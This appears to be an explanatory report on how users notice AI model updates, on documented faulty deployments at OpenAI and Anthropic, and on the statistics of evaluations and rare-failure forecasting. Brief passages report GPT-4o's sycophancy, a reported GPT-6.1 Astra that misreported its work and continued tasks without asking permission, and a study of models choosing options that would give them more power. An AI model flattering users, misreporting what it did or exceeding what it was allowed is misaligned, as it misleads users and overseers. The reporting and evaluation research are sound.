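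Participants relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed, and hardly at all on how many there were or how quickly they appeared. But a difficult portrait can make the same model seem less accurate. The accountant could likewise think the model had got worse if a week of hard questions followed a week of easy ones. Eight searches are few, though, and someone who has used an assistant daily for months may judge it better.

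People benefited a little from the new model without recognising it. They rated it as more accurate and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. They also found 63% of the true matches in the results, compared with 56% with the old model, but the matches they chose were no more likely to be correct. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to how they worked.

In a follow-up study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the two models and knew which was new. Seven generally preferred the new one. Even though they could compare the models directly, the users formed conflicting theories about how each worked. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used more features. One found the old model slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results.

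### When an update makes things worse

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how updates affect a person and an AI system working as a team. They used a simulated assembly line, where success depends on the person learning when the system tends to be wrong. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that more accurate updates could hurt the team's performance if they clashed with what people had learned, while compatible updates let teams benefit from the improvement. These results suggest that people carry old habits over to a new version, as assumed in the example of the accountant whose habits let version 2's negative flips through.

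People also accept updates that make a system less capable. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked 280 people to help train an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a simple game. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software chose a new agent that better matched their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

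Participants' choices depended heavily on which demonstration they saw. One group watched both agents play on the board where the participants had made their corrections, and another watched them play on a board where the two agents' scores differed most. When an update lowered the agent's average score over a set of 18 boards, the first group correctly kept the old agent 42% of the time, and the second group did so 73% of the time.

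Some participants who accepted a harmful update may have judged correctly from what they saw, because an agent can improve on the board a participant is watching and get worse on the others. The 42% therefore doesn't prove that participants trusted updates blindly. An accountant would make a similar mistake by asking a new version of a language model one familiar question and taking the right answer as a sign that everything else still worked. Participants were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, though one led to better decisions.

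There is less evidence about chatbots. In a test of *CRiDiT*, a tool that estimates users' trust, 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden operator sometimes inserted flaws into its answers. In 16 of 25 such cases, the trust estimate didn't change. The estimate depended mostly on whether people accepted the chatbot's answers and only slightly on how they rated them, so it could miss growing doubts in people who still accepted the answers. *CRiDiT* presents these figures as a description of what the tool recorded, not as a finding about users in general.

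Trust can also change while reliance stays the same. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied updates that changed a model's explanations for its recommendations. These changes didn't affect how often people followed the recommendations, but they could affect people's trust in the model and satisfaction with it by changing how accurate it seemed and how well its explanations fitted what people already knew. A company that tracked only how often users followed its model's recommendations would miss such a change in trust, and one that only surveyed trust could wrongly assume that behaviour had changed too.

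### Notices, warnings and hedges

The simplest remedy for unnoticed updates is to announce them. Microsoft's *Guideline 18* advises designers to tell users about major model updates so that they can recalibrate their expectations, and notes that some updates can make performance worse. An announcement tells the accountant when to start a new record, but not which answers have changed.

Solomon and colleagues' results suggest adding examples in which the old and new versions differ most. A chat assistant could show users a few of their own past questions that now get different answers. The results come from a game with coloured balls, so applying them to chat assistants is a large extrapolation. The company would also first have to rule out differences in answers that are due to chance.

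General warnings seem to have little effect. When *CRiDiT*'s software estimated that people trusted the chatbot too much, it displayed a warning to check the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. When this warning appeared alone, the trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. The wording was identical every time, so it didn't help people decide which answers to check.

The trust estimate rose after five of the nine corrected answers and fell after three. A correction can lower trust by drawing attention to a flaw the person hadn't noticed. That drop may bring trust closer to the level the system warrants, but a company that judged its corrections by whether they restored trust would count it as a failure.

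A hedge attached to a particular answer is more useful. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that hedges when it is unsure. In those judgements, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

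However, their own answers didn't become more accurate. Unlike the accountant, who could open the official guidance, these participants had no better source to turn to, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one. Hedges also help only if the model's internal confidence is informative. A misleading signal can be hard to unlearn, as it was for the participants who faced reversed confidence.

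### Showing several answers at once

A chat assistant normally gives one answer, which hides how much its answers vary. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people ten answers from GPT-4 to the same question. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all university students, considered one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, a logic puzzle about siblings, or how to balance work and life. Each saw a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted, in an order that varied between participants.

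The researchers found no statistically significant effect on trust, how much effort the task took or how human the model seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. In interviews, several people treated agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy, and one said that after getting the same main answer repeatedly they wouldn't even check Google. Someone who saw conflicting answers to the puzzle concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". But another participant took varied answers about the light bulb as a sign that the model knew a lot, whether or not all its facts were true.

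Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Their own puzzle is an example. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Keira is the oldest in her family while Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa has the elder brother. Eight of the ten answers in one set they show begin by naming Keira, although some later contradict themselves. A participant who followed the majority of these opening statements would have been wrong.

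In tests of Llama models by Pinhanez and colleagues at a temperature of 1, the smaller model was right on about 86% of the questions to which it nearly always gave the same answer, compared with 62% of all questions. Its consistency is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct. For the larger model, the figure was about 83%, barely above its overall accuracy of 80.5%, so consistency should raise a user's confidence by only two or three percentage points.

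Inconsistent answers to a repeated question are a useful warning with either model, since both were wrong more often than right on such questions. But those questions accounted for about four-fifths of the smaller model's errors and less than a fifth of the larger model's. If the accountant's assistant resembles the larger model, asking the same question ten times will expose few of its mistakes, so getting the same date ten times gives the accountant little more reason to skip the official guidance than getting it once.

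## Reports from deployment: faulty updates and what users noticed

Companies occasionally publish detailed accounts of updates that made their products worse. These accounts cover real use by millions of people and record what the company's tests missed, who noticed the fault and how long it lasted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

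The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models after the first, general stage. The model answers many requests, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether people like it. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

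An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the accountant suggests a wrong date. An answer that corrects the accountant scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while one that agrees scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the correction scores higher overall, by 0.84 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, agreement scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards agreeing.

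Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, it also gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

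A bigger user trial probably wouldn't have helped. More participants reduce the effect of chance, but flattery raises the trial's ratings however many people take part. OpenAI was in effect counting agreeable answers as successes without checking whether they were correct.

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week would have encountered the old version, the update, the update with a changed system prompt, and the old version again.

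Few users could have known this at the time. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes contained little detail about what had changed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a simple change log before each update and the option to postpone or refuse it. Another complained of absurd praise and said the model sometimes called people divine.

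OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a launch even when user trials went well.

A decision in September 2026 suggests that this last promise had some effect. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. This time the improvement didn't outweigh the regression. The problem persisted in GPT-6.2 Astra, which still failed to report some obstacles.

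### Three faults in Claude's infrastructure

Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT received the April update. In August 2025, Anthropic had faults that intermittently affected only some requests and were much harder to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the systems that ran Claude, not to the models themselves.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

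The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error.

The third fault can be traced to December 2024, when engineers found that the likeliest token sometimes disappeared. Claude models are too large for one chip, so several chips have to work out together which tokens are likeliest. Parts of that calculation used different levels of precision and so ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the code, which they thought had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens quickly. The shortcut could return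 completely wrong results, though only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Batch size normally affects an answer only through tiny rounding differences. Here it could determine whether the answer made sense, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. A user could not have distinguished this from the ordinary randomness of sampling.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month. The complaints also contradicted one another. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups probably would too. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004%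 of requests. One person could therefore accurately report that Claude was broken while another accurately reported no problem.

Overall averages hide a fault like this. Suppose Sonnet 4 answers 90% of the accountant's questions correctly on the normal servers and 60% on the wrong ones. (Anthropic doesn't give the real difference.) If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.76%, and a tester would need about 97,000 checked answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If 16% go to the wrong servers, about 270 answers would be enough. But an accountant whose requests kept going to a wrong server would get about eight wrong answers out of 20, instead of two.

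Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The evaluations also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a bad token, and still completes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

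Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's until 16 September. They reversed the second fault on 2 September, and the third on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, the company published the full explanation by 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. An accountant who had kept a careful tally still couldn't have used the dates and percentages to work out which answers came from a faulty server.

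### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, identifies three separate changes to the software around the models. Developers who used the same models through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in the product, but users still said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic added reminders that they could change it. The company restored the higher setting on 7 April.

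The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting all but the latest piece of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

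If the accountant had used Claude Code to reconcile ledgers, it might have worked well all morning and then started forgetting things after the accountant returned from a long lunch. The pattern was regular, like the hot-weather failures of Chien and Danks's sandwich robot, but few users would suspect that the lunch break was the cause.

Anthropic's staff had trouble seeing the pattern too. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and enough of the surrounding software, while Opus 4.6 did not.

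The third change was a new system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and Anthropic introduced the instruction on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. People who tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days were therefore judging the model partly by the effects of this instruction.

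### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table lists how long each fault lasted, counted to the date the company fixed it or finished withdrawing the update. For the two 2025 faults that were fixed in stages, it uses the date of the first fix.

| Fault | Began | Days until the fix | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 5 | Testers' unease before launch, then usage and feedback |
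| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 | Users' complaints |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 8 | An investigation prompted by complaints |
| Claude's faulty token selection | 25–26 August 2025 | 9–10 | The same investigation, and complaints about Opus 3 |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 34 | Users' complaints |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 15 | Users' complaints |
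| Claude Code's word limits | 16 April 2026 | 4 | Broader tests during an investigation |

People usually noticed problems before anyone measured them. The main exception was the word limit, which engineers found only because they were investigating earlier complaints. OpenAI probably caught the GPT-4o problem quickly because it affected everyone at once and was obvious in conversation. The routing fault affected few requests at first, and its effects looked like ordinary bad answers.

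Each case also made past performance a less reliable guide in a different way. The GPT-4o update changed the system, but the more serious problem was that some people liked the worse answers. In 2025, Claude could differ from one request to the next, so no single date separated the good record from the bad. Claude Code deleted reasoning after an hour's break, so success in an unbroken session was a poor guide to success on an apparently similar task in a resumed one.

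These times can't show how quickly companies find faults in general, because public reports leave out faults that nobody has found and those that companies fixed without telling anyone. Outside monitoring can reveal some unannounced changes, but it seldom shows how they affected the answers. A company that publishes more reports may also look less reliable than one that discloses less.

The companies also decide what to include in their reports. OpenAI gives no measure of how much more sycophantic GPT-4o became. Anthropic gives the share of requests affected by the routing fault, but not the share affected by the other two faults of 2025. Anthropic also says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, which may well be true, but its customers can't check it.

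Disclosure can also be easy to miss. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately sent some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users at the time. It had disclosed this, but in a 319-page safety document. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic apologised within days and said it would show users every time this happened. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on such work before the change could have attributed the weaker model's answers to Fable 5.

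### What users say about reliability

Interviews give a broader picture of how people regard AI's mistakes than provider reports, which describe a few bad weeks. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and worries. The interviews took place over one week in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

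Unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The category covers invented facts, false citations and the effort of checking, which can cancel out the time AI saves. One employee in Brazil described taking photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong.

The figure of a quarter includes everyone who mentioned unreliability, even if it wasn't their biggest concern, because people could raise several. It doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes. Everyone interviewed had a Claude account and had chosen to take part, so the sample probably left out many people who had given up on AI because of its errors. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The interviews do show that people who worry about AI also use it, because 81% of participants said that AI had already taken a step towards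 what they wanted from it.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe suggest how people manage this in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. After encountering invented answers, their 192 participants generally adjusted their trust to the context rather than losing trust in language models altogether. The accountant might likewise keep using the assistant for letters to clients but look up every foreign deadline. That is the specific trust Lee and See recommend, provided that the accountant is right about where the assistant is unreliable and an update doesn't change it.

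Trust in an assistant's answers also differs from trust in the company behind it. In another survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Neither study can show whether a faulty update changes people's trust. That would require asking the same people what they thought of the product before and after such an update, and recording how much they used it.

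### Complaints that a model "got worse"

Users were right that something had gone wrong in August 2025 and in spring 2026. But complaints that a model has got worse are weak evidence that it has, because people would make them even if the model had never changed.

Chance alone would produce some complaints. Suppose a million people each ask an assistant 20 questions, and it gets each answer right 90% of the time. About 43,000 of them will see at least five wrong answers, and about 400 will see at least eight. Now suppose 8,000 of the million get all their answers from a faulty server that is right only 60% of the time. The number who see at least eight errors rises twelvefold, to about 5,100, but the number who see at least five rises by only 17%. If people complain after five errors, the fault adds modestly to an already large number of complaints, which may be why the early reports Anthropic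 received looked like normal feedback.

People may also get an unusually good first impression. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, about one person in nine will get ten correct answers in a row at the start. Those people are probably the most likely to subscribe. On average, two of their next ten answers will be wrong, so the assistant will seem to have become less accurate after they subscribed, even though it hasn't changed.

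Success with a model also leads people to try harder tasks. An accountant who starts asking about more foreign deadlines, for example, will see more errors even if the model hasn't changed. Expectations rise too, so a user who was at first delighted that an agent could write a working program may be annoyed months later that it didn't also write the tests.

OpenAI found something like this mixture when it looked into complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a dedicated team spent a week investigating possible causes and found no single large one. Successive versions of the software performed equally well in tests. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

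Changes in how people used Codex mattered too. They were connecting it to more outside tools, and more of their sessions ran long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary. Accuracy fell with each summary in a session. Users also complained that tasks were taking much longer. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had fallen on average, but in a few of the sessions users reported, the model had kept retrying a task and waiting longer each time.

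The Codex team's conclusion is plausible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because it depended on private usage data. Finding no large fault in a week also doesn't prove that none existed. In 2026, Anthropic's own tests and staff initially failed to reproduce faults that turned out to be real.

A specific complaint is much easier to test. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users said it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

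OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit had also spread to responses without the personality. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, because its training had begun before the company found the cause.

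Unlike the goblins, a small decline in the quality of tax advice is harmful and hard to count, but users can make it more visible by saving examples. Anthropic says that user feedback and specific, reproducible examples posted by users enabled it to find and fix the 2026 faults. If an accountant reports only that the assistant "feels worse", engineers have little to work with. If the accountant sends a question that got the right date in 19 of 20 runs in March and 11 of 20 in April, engineers can rerun it.

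## Evaluation sampling: what it can and cannot make up for

The accountant's reproducible example, one question with a known answer run 20 times on each version, is a very small evaluation. Evaluation sampling extends this to hundreds or thousands of tasks. Software can ask a model 3,000 questions in an afternoon, which would take the accountant 150 working days. The tester also knows the right answers in advance, so doesn't mistake a plausible error for a success.

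Testers can also choose their tasks. If all the accountant's questions happened to suggest the right date, a tester can ask them again with a wrong date and with no date, and see whether the answers follow the suggestion. This exposes an assistant that only agrees with its user, and the tester doesn't have to trust the assistant's written reasoning.

Choosing tasks also makes estimates more precise. For example, the assistant that is right on 99% of domestic deadlines and 60% of foreign ones might serve an accountant who asks about foreign deadlines a quarter of the time. A random sample of 100 of the accountant's questions would estimate the assistant's overall accuracy with a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of 3.1 percentage points. A tester who roughly knew the two rates could instead ask 38 domestic and 62 foreign questions, then weight the results by how often the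 accountant asks each type. This would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points, which would take about 250 questions with random sampling.

### More tasks or more runs

A tester who can afford 500 runs could try 500 tasks once or 100 tasks five times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks on a test as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody sees. If *p* is the per-task success rate, the variance of the average score over *T* tasks with *K* runs each is

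Var(*p*)/*T* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*TK*).

Var(*p*)/*T* is the variance from which tasks happen to be on the test, and only adding tasks reduces it. E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*TK*) is the variance from chance within the runs, which shrinks with more tasks or more runs per task. The table gives the standard error, the square root of the sum of these two terms, for three models that each average 90% on a test of 100 tasks.

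| How the model's failures are spread | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 3.0 points | 1.3 points | 0 |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, 20% succeed half the time | 3.0 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Each task always succeeds or always fails | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

The top and bottom rows are the earlier models A and B. Running each task five times more than halves the error for A but does not reduce it for B. Running 500 different tasks once each would reduce the error to 1.3 points for all three models, so new tasks are at least as good as repeats for estimating an average. But only repeats can distinguish A from B or estimate pass^*k*.

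New tasks usually cost more than repeats, because someone has to write them and establish the answers. If a new task costs *R* times as much as one run, the most precise estimate for the money comes from

*K* = √(*R* × E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / Var(*p*)).

In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes E[*p*(1 − *p*)] twice Var(*p*). Compared with one run per task, two runs then cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds. If a new task costs as much as 50 runs, the formula gives ten runs per task.

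Some of those runs should use different wording. *GYROval* cites an analysis in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a test's reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also cites a study that tried 100 prompt templates on a large exam. Scores on a single subject typically differed by about 10% between the best and worst templates, a difference that repeating one template would have missed.

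### Why Miller warns against a temperature of 0

Miller advises against trying to remove chance from the runs by setting the temperature to 0, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that setting.

Suppose a model's success rates *p* on the tasks in a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0, tasks with a rate above one half always succeed and the rest always fail. The average stays at 50%, but Var(*p*) triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per task, the total variance is the same as before, but more runs per task no longer reduce it.

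The temperature can also change the score itself. In the earlier example where the score rose from 67% to 75%, the rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, and the test overstates how well the model does for people who use it at temperature 1. (*GYROval*'s summary merges these two examples into one.) Developers can't set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the question of which temperature to test at no longer arises with those models.

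### Related questions and small tests

The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get most of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The usual squared standard error gains an extra term,

(1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

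where *n* is the number of questions, *s̄* is the average score and the sum covers every pair of different questions from the same group. If scores within a group tend to rise and fall together, the term is positive and the error grows.

For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. The test is about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into several languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error, but on another reading test the increase was only a tenth. If the accountant writes ten questions about each of six countries, the effective sample size is between 6 and 60.

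The usual 95% interval is also less reliable on small tests. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score and relies on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small tests for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They did so less often with fewer questions, and after a perfect score the interval has zero width.

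They recommend the Wilson interval (1927) or a Bayesian interval based on the Beta-Bernoulli model. The table compares the usual interval with Wilson's.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 right out of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 right out of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 90 right out of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 right out of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

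Miller recommends the usual interval for tests with many questions, so his disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the usual method becomes safe, and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use. The choice of method matters more now that tests are getting smaller. Good expert-level questions are expensive, and one set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million to produce. When Bowyer and colleagues tested methods on questions that come in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals at every size they tried.

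The Bayesian approach can also estimate the chance that an update improved the model, which is what a user is most likely to ask about. For example, the old version might get 18 of 20 questions right and the new one all 20. If the tester starts with no view about either version, there is an 88% chance that the new one is better at questions of that kind.

### The cost of detecting a change

Suppose an update lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs

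*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02²,

or about 3,800 independent trials of each version. The accountant would need 190 working days to put that many questions to the new version alone.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other and the shared difficulty cancels out. The number then depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. If the update breaks 3% of cases and fixes 1%, about 780 tasks are enough to detect the two-point drop in accuracy. If it breaks 6% and fixes 4%, the drop is the same size, but detecting it takes about 1,950 tasks.

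Miller gives a formula for planning such tests. Under reasonable assumptions, detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions. A test with 198 questions, each run once per model, can reliably detect only a difference of 13 points or more. Running each question ten times lowers that threshold to 7.5 points. Many well-known tests are about this size or smaller, so a new version's lead of two or three points on one of them may be due to chance.

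Testers have to repeat all this work with every update. If a provider replaces the model every two months, a tester who needs 780 tasks each time will run about 4,700 a year. The computing may be cheap, but someone has to keep the correct answers up to date, since tax deadlines also change. The tester should also save the old version's responses, because the provider may have retired that version before anyone wants to compare the two.

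### Regression suites and release gates

Developers who can postpone an update can make these comparisons a condition of adopting it. Chishti and colleagues propose a scheme that sets a separate standard for each kind of harm. Under this scheme, the company runs every prompt several times and records the model's name and the date. If a group of tests falls short, the company changes the prompt, revises the workflow or switches to a fallback model, and tests again before adopting the update.

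They distinguish this from monitoring, which can show that a model's output has shifted but not which shifts matter or what to do about them. In their small trial, Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. That program might pass a general coding benchmark, but it would break software that expected Python.

Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and present the choice of thresholds and the number of runs as open problems. Both are hard to choose because test results vary by chance. A gate that requires more than 95% of 100 tests to pass would block a version with a true success rate of 97% about 18% of the time, and let through a version with a true rate of 93% about 16% of the time. A tester would need about 630 tests to have an 80% chance of confirming that the better version's true rate exceeds 95%.

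Extra gates raise the number of false alarms. If a company tests ten kinds of risk and each gate has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless update, 40% of harmless updates will fail at least one. A gate that allows no failures can still be too weak, because a version that writes insecure code once in 200 attempts has a 61% chance of passing 100 tests without an error.

It is also hard to know whether a test suite covers enough. Testers of ordinary software have systematic methods, such as trying values just inside and just outside a limit. Chishti and colleagues know of no equivalent for requests in ordinary language, and wrote their own prompts from the failures they could foresee, an approach that protects best against faults someone has already encountered.

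### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. A tester would need about 300,000 trials, by the 3/*n* rule, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before any occur. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. They can estimate even a one-in-a-million chance from the model's token probabilities, without running it a million times. Most of the risk usually comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so they estimate how high the largest probability will be as the number of requests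 grows.

They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, a straight line means that

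−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants that come from the fitted line.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, one request in 10,000 will have about a 1-in-460 chance, and one in 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no failures.

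Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

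The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. Even a tenfold error matters to a company that needs to know whether to expect ten failures a day or 100.

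The method also predicted how often ordinary instructions would lead a model to make bad choices. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions that each included a bad option, such as one that would give the model more power. The forecast of the highest chance of choosing such an option was off by five percentage points on average.

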